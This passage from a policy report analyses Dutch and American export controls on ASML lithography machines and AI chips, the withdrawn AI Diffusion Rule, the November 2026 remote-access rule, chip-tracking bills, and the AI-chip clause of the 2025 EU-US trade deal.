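In September 2024 Schreinemacher's successor, Reinette Klever, added the older machines to the Dutch control list. Her amendment, the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), covered machines with an alignment error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. BIS had updated its own rules the day before, and the Dutch passages on lithography adopted American wording, as Sterling points out. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) described the switch from American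 to Dutch licences as a technical change that would not affect the company's financial outlook.

The Dutch requirement is broader than the American one it replaced because it covers exports to any buyer outside the EU, whereas the American zero threshold applied only to advanced chip production.

| Machines | Period | Licence required from |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Throughout | The Netherlands, which has allowed none to go to China |
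| NXT:2000i and later DUV immersion models | From 1 September 2023 | The Netherlands, under its national list |
| | From 15 November 2025 | The Netherlands, under the common EU list |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | From 17 November 2023 | The United States, for advanced chip production |
| | From 7 September 2024 | The Netherlands, under its national list |
| Certain measuring and inspection equipment | From 1 April 2025 | The Netherlands, under its national list |

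### Why the December 2024 rules spared the Netherlands

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted the Netherlands and other allies from its December 2024 equipment rules, officially because they could restrict the equipment themselves. The exemption also had practical advantages for Washington. BIS had found that Chinese companies of concern kept buying equipment made outside the United States with American technology. If the Dutch government already licensed those sales, a second licence from Washington would have added little and given ASML a reason to replace its American parts. Commenters on the 2022 rules had warned of this risk.

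The exemption depends partly on where a shipment starts. For one category of equipment, a Dutch company still needs an American licence to supply certain companies on the Entity List if it ships from a country outside a group of close American partners. It also needs a licence to transfer such equipment to a new user within China.

### Measuring equipment and upgrades

Six weeks after the American rules came out, Klever announced another extension, which took effect on 1 April 2025. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) describes it as covering only a very limited number of technologies, but the list in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) is fairly long. It includes systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or less on a patterned wafer, and systems that measure the alignment of layers to within half a nanometre.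 A factory needs both to find out why its chips fail. Klever also added cleaning equipment, more deposition equipment and software for designing DUV masks.

Another new entry covers equipment that raises the hourly output of a controlled DUV machine by 1% or more. This affects machines that Chinese factories already own. Making advanced chips without EUV takes a lot of machine time, and a faster machine would save some of it.

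### ASML's sales and China's chips

ASML's sales to China rose sharply after the Netherlands announced its controls. China's share of the company's machine sales went from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and 41% in 2024, according to ASML's annual results. In the first half of 2024 it was 49%. The share fell to 33% in 2025, the figure Bruegel cites. That was still more than double the share before the controls. CSIS gives 27% for 2025, perhaps because it counts revenue differently.

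Some of the increase was stockpiling. Chinese chipmakers knew from March 2023 that the Netherlands would restrict the best DUV machines, and ASML warned them not to expect deliveries of these from 2024 onward, so they had most of a year to buy. ASML also said at the time that it was catching up on Chinese orders it had been unable to fill during the chip shortage, because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Sales shares do not show how much each effect contributed. They also include many machines for older types of chip, which the controls deliberately did not cover.

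The controls have not kept Chinese chipmaking at the level Washington chose. BIS aimed its equipment rules at processors of the 14- and 16-nanometre generations and newer, but SMIC was producing seven-nanometre chips by 2023. According to Sterling, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that Chinese companies could reach five and eventually three nanometres with DUV machines. But he expected a growing share of the chips to be defective, which would make production uneconomic. Fouquet has an interest in playing down the danger of the machines he sells, but his account fits ECFR's finding that SMIC and Huawei have struggled to raise their output.

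Lithography is also where China has made the least progress in replacing foreign machines. Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs, according to CSIS. In December 2025 China began requiring its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers. It then gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year waivers to import foreign DUV machines for their Chinese plants. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition equipment is at or near the level needed for advanced chips, but there is no comparable substitute for ASML's machines.

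The controls have therefore probably limited how many advanced chips China can make more than how advanced those chips are. This matters a great deal for AI because training and running large models takes very large numbers of chips. The effect would be stronger if the Netherlands had acted before Chinese factories built up their stock of DUV machines, which ASML may still service.

### What the Commission and other member states did

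The Commission had no vote on any of these measures. The Netherlands notified the Commission and the other member states of its national list and lobbied them for support. Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer that she did not expect many governments to copy the list, because few countries have companies that make such equipment. No member state had yet used the procedure for adopting another member state's controls.

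According to Techzine, when MPs urged her to raise the American restrictions in Brussels, she agreed but warned that not all member states wanted to discuss them at European level. The Netherlands also faced Beijing's displeasure alone. The Tweede Kamer's *China* (2023) records that in April 2023 she had to respond to a newspaper report that China had warned the Dutch cabinet over ASML.

The EU updated its common list in November 2025. According to the *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2025), the Netherlands already controlled all but two of the added items, and the government knew of no Dutch company that made or exported either of those two. Dutch customs replaced the existing national licences with licences under the EU regulation.

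Van Gerven (2025), in *EU centralizes export controls, easing pressure on Dutch tech firms*, wrote that the change would shield individual countries from geopolitical pressure. This is partly true. The Dutch government can now point to a rule that binds all 27 member states, but the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, the machines over which it clashed with Washington, remain only on the Dutch list, along with the measuring equipment and the upgrades. Van Gerven also wrote that the Commission was taking over enforcement, but enforcement remains national.

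### A Dutch decision or an American one

The Dutch government has a reasonable case that it acted for its own reasons. Its framework for chip exports is almost two years older than the American rules of October 2022. In 2023 it set its threshold at 1.50 nanometres and left out machines that Washington wanted to restrict, which a government simply following orders would not have done. Its reason for changing the threshold in 2024 is also plausible. Klever said in the government's announcement, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), that technological advances had increased the security risks. Huawei's phone with the seven-nanometre chip had gone on sale two months after the Dutch published their first list, and it showed that a factory could make such chips with DUV machines.

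The timing suggests otherwise. The Netherlands announced its first list within two months of the January understanding, and its second list, which used American wording, came one day after BIS revised its own rules. By then BIS had controlled the older machines for ten months where it mattered most, so listing them added little to security. The main effect was to return the licensing decision to The Hague. According to TrendForce, Bloomberg saw the step as an attempt to take the initiative instead of following the United States, though the American rule had been written to encourage that response.

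CSIS describes the Dutch and Japanese measures as "partly in response to U.S. pressure", and "partly" seems right. The Dutch government shared the concern about Chinese military use, but American pressure largely determined when it acted and, by 2024, which machines it covered. The government kept the decision on each licence, which leaves it room to differ from Washington, although the partial revocation announced in January 2024 was in line with what Washington wanted.

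The United States kept up its pressure after these concessions. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other countries could not be allowed to undermine American controls by "backfilling", or selling what American companies are barred from selling. He threatened unilateral action if countries such as the Netherlands and Japan did not cooperate, according to *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (van Gerven, 2025).

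## The AI Diffusion Rule and Europe's access to American AI chips

ASML's machines gave the Netherlands bargaining power, but European buyers of AI chips are in a weaker position because nearly all the chips they want come from American companies. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have capped the number of AI chips that most countries, including many EU member states, could buy. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026.

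### Three groups of countries

Before the rule, a company could ship AI chips to a European buyer without an American licence, unless the buyer belonged to a group based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS now required a licence for every country in the world and then relaxed the requirement for some. The regulatory text, which survives in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online archive of AI law, creates three groups:

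| Group | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt | The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members | No licence for companies based there, once the buyer has signed a certificate |
| Capped | Countries in neither of the other groups | A licence, which BIS would normally grant until the country reached its cap |
| Barred | Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, and also Macau | A licence, which BIS would normally refuse |

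The ten exempt EU members were Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other 17 were Portugal, Greece, Austria, Luxembourg, Malta, Cyprus and all 11 members in central and eastern Europe, including Poland, Czechia and the Baltic states.

Security ties do not easily explain this division. Poland and the Baltic states belong to NATO and did not get free access, while Ireland is outside NATO and did. The division also contradicted a BIS decision from six weeks earlier, which exempted every EU member except Cyprus and Malta from new licensing rules for chipmaking equipment because BIS trusted them to control those exports themselves.

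### What a national cap would have bought

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by bit length. The EU later used the same measure for AI chips in its common list. Nvidia's H100 and H200 both have a TPP of roughly 15,800.

Each capped country could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. Dividing this by 15,800 gives 50,000 H100s, the figure that Digital Policy Alert's *Issued interim final rule on export controls* also uses. The other allowances convert in the same way:

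| Allowance | TPP | In H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer and year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| National cap, doubled after assurances to Washington | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved national operator, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

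Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 with about 100,000 H100s. Under the ordinary cap, Poland, with more than 36 million people, could have licensed half that number over three years. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would have refused further applications.

Because the cap was measured in processing performance, it would also have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. A capped country could have imported about 22,000 of them.

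In practice the caps were looser than these figures suggest. They counted only licensed chips, and the exemption for small orders let a buyer receive up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, which is enough for most university supercomputers. More importantly, cloud companies that BIS had approved in advance did not count towards the national cap.

### Where approved cloud companies could build

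The Diffusion Rule offered two kinds of advance approval. A company based in an exempt country could become a "universal" operator and build data centres in any country that was not barred. Companies from capped countries could apply only as "national" operators, which required a separate approval for each country and an arrangement between their own government and Washington. Both kinds of operator had to meet strict security standards, including a ban on windows in server rooms.

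Universal operators also could not place more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the exempt countries, or more than 7% in any one non-exempt country. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have placed 250,000 in capped countries, including up to 70,000 in Poland. Those 70,000 would have exceeded Poland's whole national cap, but BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that they would not have counted towards it.

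Poland would thus still have had access to AI computing power, but the rule would have pushed Polish companies to rent it from foreign cloud providers, mostly American ones, when they might have preferred to own the chips. The EU's policy of technological sovereignty is meant to reduce this dependence.

### A border inside the single market

Goods move freely between EU member states, and the Dual-use Regulation lets companies send nearly all listed items from one member state to another without a licence. The Diffusion Rule would have divided this market in several places.

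A German company that bought AI chips under the exemption had to certify that it would not pass them to a company located or headquartered outside the exempt countries without permission from BIS. It would have needed American approval to sell its used servers to a buyer in Prague. The exemption also depended on the owner's nationality, so a Polish company building a data centre in Berlin could not use the exemption and had to apply for a licence, although BIS would normally grant one. A Dutch data centre could not rent out chips bought under the exemption to a Polish developer for training the largest closed-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer keeps private.

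The rule would also have influenced where companies invested. An operator choosing between Saxony in Germany and Silesia in Poland would have had one more reason to choose Saxony. Of the first seven sites the EU itself chose for publicly funded "AI factories" in December 2024, two were in Greece and Luxembourg, whose access to chips the rule would have restricted.

Washington also offered to double a country's cap if its government gave assurances. This gave each capped member state a reason to negotiate alone, even though the EU normally conducts trade policy for all its members.

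The Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, and Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said in a joint statement that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Poland had just taken over the rotating presidency of the Council, and its digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, publicly criticised the restrictions. American industry was at least as critical. Nvidia called the rule misguided, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that customers in capped countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Both companies stood to lose sales, but Smith's argument also applied to Europe, where buyers who could not rely on American chips had a reason to look for others.

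### The case for the rule and its withdrawal

BIS explained its reasoning in the rule's preamble, which frtracker.app's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) reproduces. It repeated the fears of cyberattacks, surveillance and new weapons behind its earlier chip controls, but it also wanted to allow the large benefits it expected, for example in healthcare and education, if trustworthy operators ran the models securely. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the rule would keep the most advanced technology "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries", according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

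A worldwide licensing system makes smuggling harder to hide than a list of forbidden destinations does. If only exports to China need a licence, a smuggler can order chips through another country, and BIS may never learn of the sale. Under the Diffusion Rule, any large order from a company in a capped country would have required an application and a purchase order, unless the company had advance approval. This argument is strongest for countries through which many chips were already reaching China, and much weaker for Portugal or Estonia, which had little AI computing to divert and where EU export controls also applied.

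On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The Commission and Nvidia had raised similar objections in January. However, the administration had its own reasons to drop the rule, including a wish to sell more chips abroad, so it is unclear how much European complaints influenced the decision.

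### Eighteen months without a replacement

BIS did not repeal the Diffusion Rule at that point. The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026. For those 18 months, buyers in Poland and the other member states without exempt status relied on a promise not to enforce the requirement. In practice, they could buy AI chips on the same terms as buyers in Germany.

The gap caused more trouble elsewhere. Since November 2023, companies with a parent in China had needed a licence wherever they were located, but the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, some sellers could argue that the requirement had lapsed too. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported concerns that Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences.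 On 31 May 2026, BIS said in guidance that the requirement had applied all along (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement*). BIS did not order data centres to stop using chips they might have received without a valid licence.

The administration promoted exports while it worked on a replacement for the rule. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for selling complete American AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government supports those it selects with diplomacy and public finance. The packages still have to comply with export controls, so European buyers get no exemption through the programme. A month later, in its trade deal with Washington, the EU said it intended to buy American AI chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

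In early 2026 the Commerce Department also drafted a new worldwide licensing system. The largest purchases would reportedly have depended on agreements between governments and on foreign investment in the United States. The department withdrew the draft in March.

Meanwhile the administration began to review H200 sales to China case by case, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but BIS requires a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. The importer presumably pays Trump's previously announced 25% charge as a tariff when the chips enter the United States, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government chose a tariff on imports.

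Exporters must also certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. European customers compete for the same TSMC output but have no such protection. China could apply for a chip more capable than the H100 a year after the Diffusion Rule would have limited Poland to 50,000 H100s.

### Megaspeed and the rule of November 2026

In November 2026 a smuggling investigation pushed Washington back towards tighter controls. It concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips for data centres in Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that put Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia at $12 billion and suggest that some of the chips may have gone to China.

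In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that Commerce had begun the investigation in 2024 and had asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The following month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. On 8 December 2026 it linked Megaspeed to a multibillion-dollar scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips (Farrell, 2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

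The affair offers some support for the Diffusion Rule. At roughly $40,000 per chip, $12 billion buys 300,000 chips, six times the rule's cap for a country such as Singapore. Under the rule, Nvidia could not lawfully have supplied that many there unless BIS had first examined and approved the operator. Yet Commerce asked Nvidia for its records in the same month it dropped the rule.

BIS announced a new rule in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. Unusually, BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the national caps, and replaces them with two narrower controls.

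One measure requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, but European companies are not. For example, a French cloud provider now needs an American licence to equip a data centre in São Paulo with these chips.

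The other control concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. It applies to data centres anywhere, including Europe. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Operators have to add up the computing power across sites that they run as a single system.

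A Frankfurt data centre owner who bought chips years ago for European customers would need a BIS licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer, because this changes how the chips are used. The requirement applies even if the owner had no part in the original export. Under the rule, an operator that already had such customers has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The control does not cover systems that recommend products or videos, so much of what TikTok does in its European data centres is probably exempt.

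The United States exempts countries with equivalent controls from its own rules on chipmaking machines. The November rule has no such exemption for rented computing power. The common EU list covers AI chips but not renting time on them, so for such rentals a European operator is subject only to the American rule, and its national authorities have no say in the licence.

The November rule also keeps one part of the Diffusion Rule that matters for Europe. Morrison Foerster point out that the foreign direct product rule for AI chips still applies worldwide, so chips for European buyers remain under American law even when they need no licence. No EU member is on the list of five countries, but the Commerce Secretary can add "any additional country" after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has also threatened new licence requirements for countries that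 tolerate evasion.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

### Two bills on chip sales

Congress is moving towards tighter export controls. By 8 December 2026 the House of Representatives had added the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, to its annual defence bill. None of the three was law at that point, but according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, Congress was expected to pass the new controls within days.

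The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat sales of advanced AI chips to China somewhat like arms sales. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress before licensing them, and Congress could vote to block a sale. This would make it harder to reverse the H200 policy within months, the way the H20 policy was reversed in 2025. The act would affect European buyers mainly by changing how many chips are left for them.

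The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip AI chips with a way to check whether the chips have ended up in a forbidden country. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 applies to chips exported "to or within a foreign country", according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), so it would also cover exports to allies, including those in Europe. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year after enactment to impose it.

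The options would place very different demands on a European data centre. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, written declarations by the company, and signals from the chips themselves. Declarations would require the operator to do little more than keep an inventory. Inspections would require it to admit auditors acting for a foreign government, which a data centre that handles state secrets or hospital records might refuse.

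The third option relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip said to be in Frankfurt responds to a server in Amsterdam within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres from that server. A chip in Beijing would need at least 78 milliseconds to respond to a server in Frankfurt, about 7,800 kilometres away. Response times can therefore show that a chip is not in China, though not which building it is in. The Diffusion Rule had already mentioned such measurements as a way for approved operators to prove where their chips were.

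In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. The physics is simple enough that Nvidia could probably meet the requirements for chips in ordinary commercial data centres, as Foster says.

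Sites that keep their computers off the internet for security reasons would have more difficulty with location checks, because their chips could not respond to an outside server. European defence ministries and intelligence services run such systems, and they would have to open a connection or ask Washington to accept an inspection or a declaration instead. Commercial operators could connect their chips more easily, but they would have to run American-supplied software that regularly reports to a server they don't control. European governments that worry about depending on American technology are unlikely to welcome location checks, even though the checks would not give anyone the power to switch a chip off.

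## The 2025 trade deal and its clause on AI chips

Two months after the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, the EU and the United States made AI chips part of a much larger tariff deal. Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on its outline on 27 July 2025 at his golf resort in Turnberry, Scotland. Without a deal, EU exports would have faced a 30% American tariff on top of ordinary duties, according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament challenges US-EU Trade deal while rallying around digital autonomy*. The EU accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports, promised to abolish its tariffs on American industrial goods, and announced large purchases of American energy and AI chips.

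### The wording on chips

The EU and the United States published the terms on 21 August. The chip clause is in the point on energy in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025). The EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also "plans to work with the United States to adopt and maintain" security requirements in line with the American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". In return, the United States "will endeavour to facilitate" these sales once the EU has introduced the requirements.

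The statement does not mention China, but the South China Morning Post notes that "destinations of concern" is a common euphemism for it. The German Marshall Fund (2025), a think tank, found that the July announcement already included the purchase, but the August text added the language on leakage. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said the Americans wanted to be sure that chips sold to Europe would stay there. He added that meeting such requirements would be "nothing new" for European companies, according to Nextgov's *US and EU agree to trade framework prioritizing secure chip sales* (2025).

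As written, the American promise gave the EU little. The United States offered only to try, and only after the EU had acted. BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for European buyers at the time, so they could already buy the chips freely. The EU could hope that the United States would not impose new restrictions.

Four days after the joint statement, Trump said he might restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In November 2025 he said that Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips would be reserved for American companies, as Calcara and Meyers recount. Neither threat became a rule for Europe.

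### Who would buy the chips

The joint statement is "a political text and not legally binding", according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement*. The EU therefore has no legal obligation to buy the chips, though Trump could respond with tariffs if it buys too few.

The Commission does not buy chips for companies and cannot order them to buy any. The EU and its member states do buy supercomputers together, through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and they plan to support much larger AI data centres. In *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, published in September 2025 by CEPA, a Washington think tank, Pablo Chavez, a technology policy expert who once worked for Google and Microsoft, put the total for these programmes at about $26 billion. Some $23 billion of that was for data centres that the EU had not yet awarded, and much of the money would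 go on buildings and running costs. If half of the $26 billion went on chips, public programmes would cover $13 billion, about a third of the $40 billion pledge. Private companies and national governments would have to buy the rest.

Chavez also points out that the energy pledge runs to 2028, while the chip pledge has no deadline. The currency is uncertain too. Akin's *EU Pledges to Buy €40 Billion of US AI Chips* (2025) reports that the July announcement gave the sum in euros, and the Commission's questions and answers also use euros. €40 billion was then worth about $46 billion. When the Commission addressed how it had calculated its purchase commitments, it linked the energy figure to replacing Russian gas, but said only that chips were essential to Europe's technological edge. All this suggests that negotiators chose a round number rather than adding up planned orders.

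### What Europe would have bought anyway

There is no official figure for what European buyers spend on AI chips, but a rough estimate is possible. Calcara and Meyers put Europe's share of the world's AI computing power at 4%. Nvidia, by far the largest seller, reported data-centre sales of about $115 billion in the year to January 2025 and about $194 billion in the following year. If Europe accounts for 4% of these sales, it would reach $40 billion as follows:

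| Nvidia's yearly data-centre sales | Europe's 4% | Time to reach $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $115 billion (year to January 2025) | $4.6 billion | Nearly 9 years |
| $194 billion (year to January 2026) | $7.8 billion | About 5 years |
| $388 billion (double the previous row) | $15.5 billion | About 2½ years |

In the last two rows, ordinary demand would reach $40 billion between early 2028 and late 2030, even without a pledge. The estimate could be too high, because Europe's share of new chips may be smaller than its share of existing computing power, or too low, because it leaves out AMD and other American sellers.

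The answer also depends on which data centres count as the EU's "computing centres", and the text leaves this open. If a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands counts, American cloud companies will buy a good part of the $40 billion themselves, and the pledge is much less demanding than if only European-owned centres count.

It also creates no register of purchases and no body to count them, and it is unclear whether anyone is counting them. Trade statistics would be a poor substitute, because a chip shipped from TSMC in Taiwan to a data centre in France does not appear in them as an American export, even though Nvidia earns the money. For the same reason, the purchases would do little to reduce the American trade deficit with Europe, which was Trump's main complaint.

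### Security requirements without a list

The clause on leakage could matter more than the purchase because it concerns the EU's own rules. To "adopt and maintain" requirements in line with American ones, the EU might have to change its rules whenever Washington changes its own. The Commission reads the clause more narrowly, saying that the EU "only commits to work closely with the US" to keep state-of-the-art AI chips away from untrustworthy parties.

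In August 2025 it would have been hard to say which American standards the EU should adopt, because the only detailed ones for data centres abroad were in the abandoned Diffusion Rule.

The EU added AI chips to its common control list that November, which addresses the kind of leakage that Šefčovič said worried the Americans. But the member states had made the commitments behind that list by May, two months before Turnberry, so the trade deal did not cause the addition.

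It remains unclear whether the EU and the United States agreed on specific requirements, or whether any European government has put them into law. In their April 2026 review of transatlantic cooperation, Calcara and Meyers discussed the purchases but named no EU measure that carried out the security undertaking.

Chavez feared that the clause would in effect bring back the Diffusion Rule's tiers, and that the United States could approve European data centres one by one, inspect them, and require chips to stay at authorised sites. BIS has not gone that far, and its rule of November 2026 requires no licence for ordinary sales to European buyers. But the rule does not exempt European data centres from its controls on rented computing power, even though the EU promised to match American requirements.

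Washington has instead offered financing and preferential export licensing to sellers selected for its programme to export complete American AI systems, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), by the Berlin think tank GPPi. A European buyer might therefore get chips more easily by also taking American cloud services and models, a different bargain from the one in the joint statement.

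### The 15% ceiling on chip tariffs

The joint statement also covers American tariffs on chips from Europe. Section 232 of a 1962 American trade law lets the president impose tariffs on imports that threaten national security, and the Commerce Department was already investigating semiconductors under it. The United States said it "intends to promptly ensure" that any such tariff on EU chips would not exceed 15%, including the ordinary duty. For most other goods, it used the stronger word "commits".

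The tariff ceiling covers goods that originate in the EU. It would help Infineon and STMicroelectronics sell European-made car and industrial chips in the United States, but it doesn't help with AI chips because Europe makes very few of them.

In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow range of AI chips and products containing them. The main text of his proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Trump, 2026), makes no exception for the EU, which is hard to reconcile with the ceiling. The tariff nevertheless costs European chipmakers almost nothing. It exempts chips for use in American data centres, and chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Europe never enter the United States. However, a server maker that imports a $40,000 chip into Texas and sends the finished server to Germany could owe about $10,000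 on the chip, and the proclamation rules out a refund when the goods leave the country.

Europe has more to lose from the second phase, which under the proclamation would bring "significant" tariffs on semiconductors in general and on chipmaking equipment. In September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a broad chip tariff was still planned, with exemptions for companies that commit to manufacturing in America, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

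It is uncertain whether the ceiling would protect ASML. Von der Leyen announced in July 2025 that semiconductor equipment would be free of tariffs, and *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (Stan, 2026) still listed it as exempt, but the August text does not include it among the exempt goods. On a $200 million EUV machine, a 25% tariff would come to $50 million, compared with $30 million under the ceiling. Intel or TSMC's factory in Arizona would pay this as the importer, which gives Washington its own reason to exempt the machines.

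The best evidence that the ceiling will hold is Trump's treatment of drones, which the joint statement had not mentioned. In August 2026 he announced Section 232 tariffs of up to 100% on drones but capped the EU's rate at 15%, according to *Trump's drone tariffs hit 100%, Europe capped at 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### From the Supreme Court to the final vote

The EU needed legislation to abolish its tariffs on American goods, but Trump's threats to take over Greenland delayed it. Then, in February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had based on an emergency powers law, including the "reciprocal" tariffs at the centre of the deal. The ruling did not affect the Section 232 tariffs on chips or cars, which have a different legal basis.

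Within a day Trump used another law to impose a 150-day tariff on imports from all countries. He first set it at 10% and then raised it to 15%, according to the February issue of the *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's European association. The new tariff threatened the EU's main gain from the deal, a 15% rate that included the ordinary duty. A machine with an ordinary duty of 4% would be charged 15% in all under the deal, but 19% if the new tariff were added to the ordinary duty. The European Parliament put the legislation on hold, and senior members spoke of "pure tariff chaos".

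The ruling also weakened the case for the deal, since Trump could no longer use the emergency law to threaten the EU with a 30% tariff. But he could still impose tariffs on its cars, and he demanded that the EU finish by 4 July, the 250th anniversary of American independence, or face a 25% tariff on cars and parts, according to *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards* (Huang, 2026).

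Parliament approved the legislation on 16 June 2026 by 440 votes to 151, with 50 abstentions, and the Council followed on 25 June. Lawmakers made the tariff cuts expire on 31 December 2029 unless the EU renews them, and allowed the EU to withdraw them earlier if the United States breaks its side of the deal, according to the June issue of SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026).

These votes concerned tariffs, though they are often described as ratifying the whole deal. They did not oblige anyone to buy chips or adopt American security requirements, and they did not make the chips cheaper, because the EU already charged no duty on them.

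The tariff truce may not last. On 25 November 2026 the United States proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners, including the EU, over what it calls excess factory capacity. They could take effect in January (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). The 15% tariff ceiling will hold only if Washington counts the new tariffs towards it.

### A cheap promise or a deeper dependence

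The economist Paul Krugman argued in *Fossil Fool* that Europe had made only "apparent concessions", because the Commission cannot tell companies where to invest or what energy to buy. He was not writing about chips, but his argument fits them even better, because European companies need AI chips and nearly all of those on offer are American. By contrast, these companies had no obvious need for $750 billion of American energy, and in *All the trade promises the EU and the US never meant to keep*, Gijs, Munster and colleagues (2026) judged that pledge unrealistic from the start.

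The additional tariffs the EU avoided were large by comparison. It exported goods worth about €530 billion to the United States in 2024, and the 15% rate applies to about 70% of its exports, according to the South China Morning Post. At unchanged volumes, an extra 15 percentage points on those exports would have added about €56 billion a year in duties. American importers would have paid the duties but would have passed part of the cost back to European suppliers or bought less.

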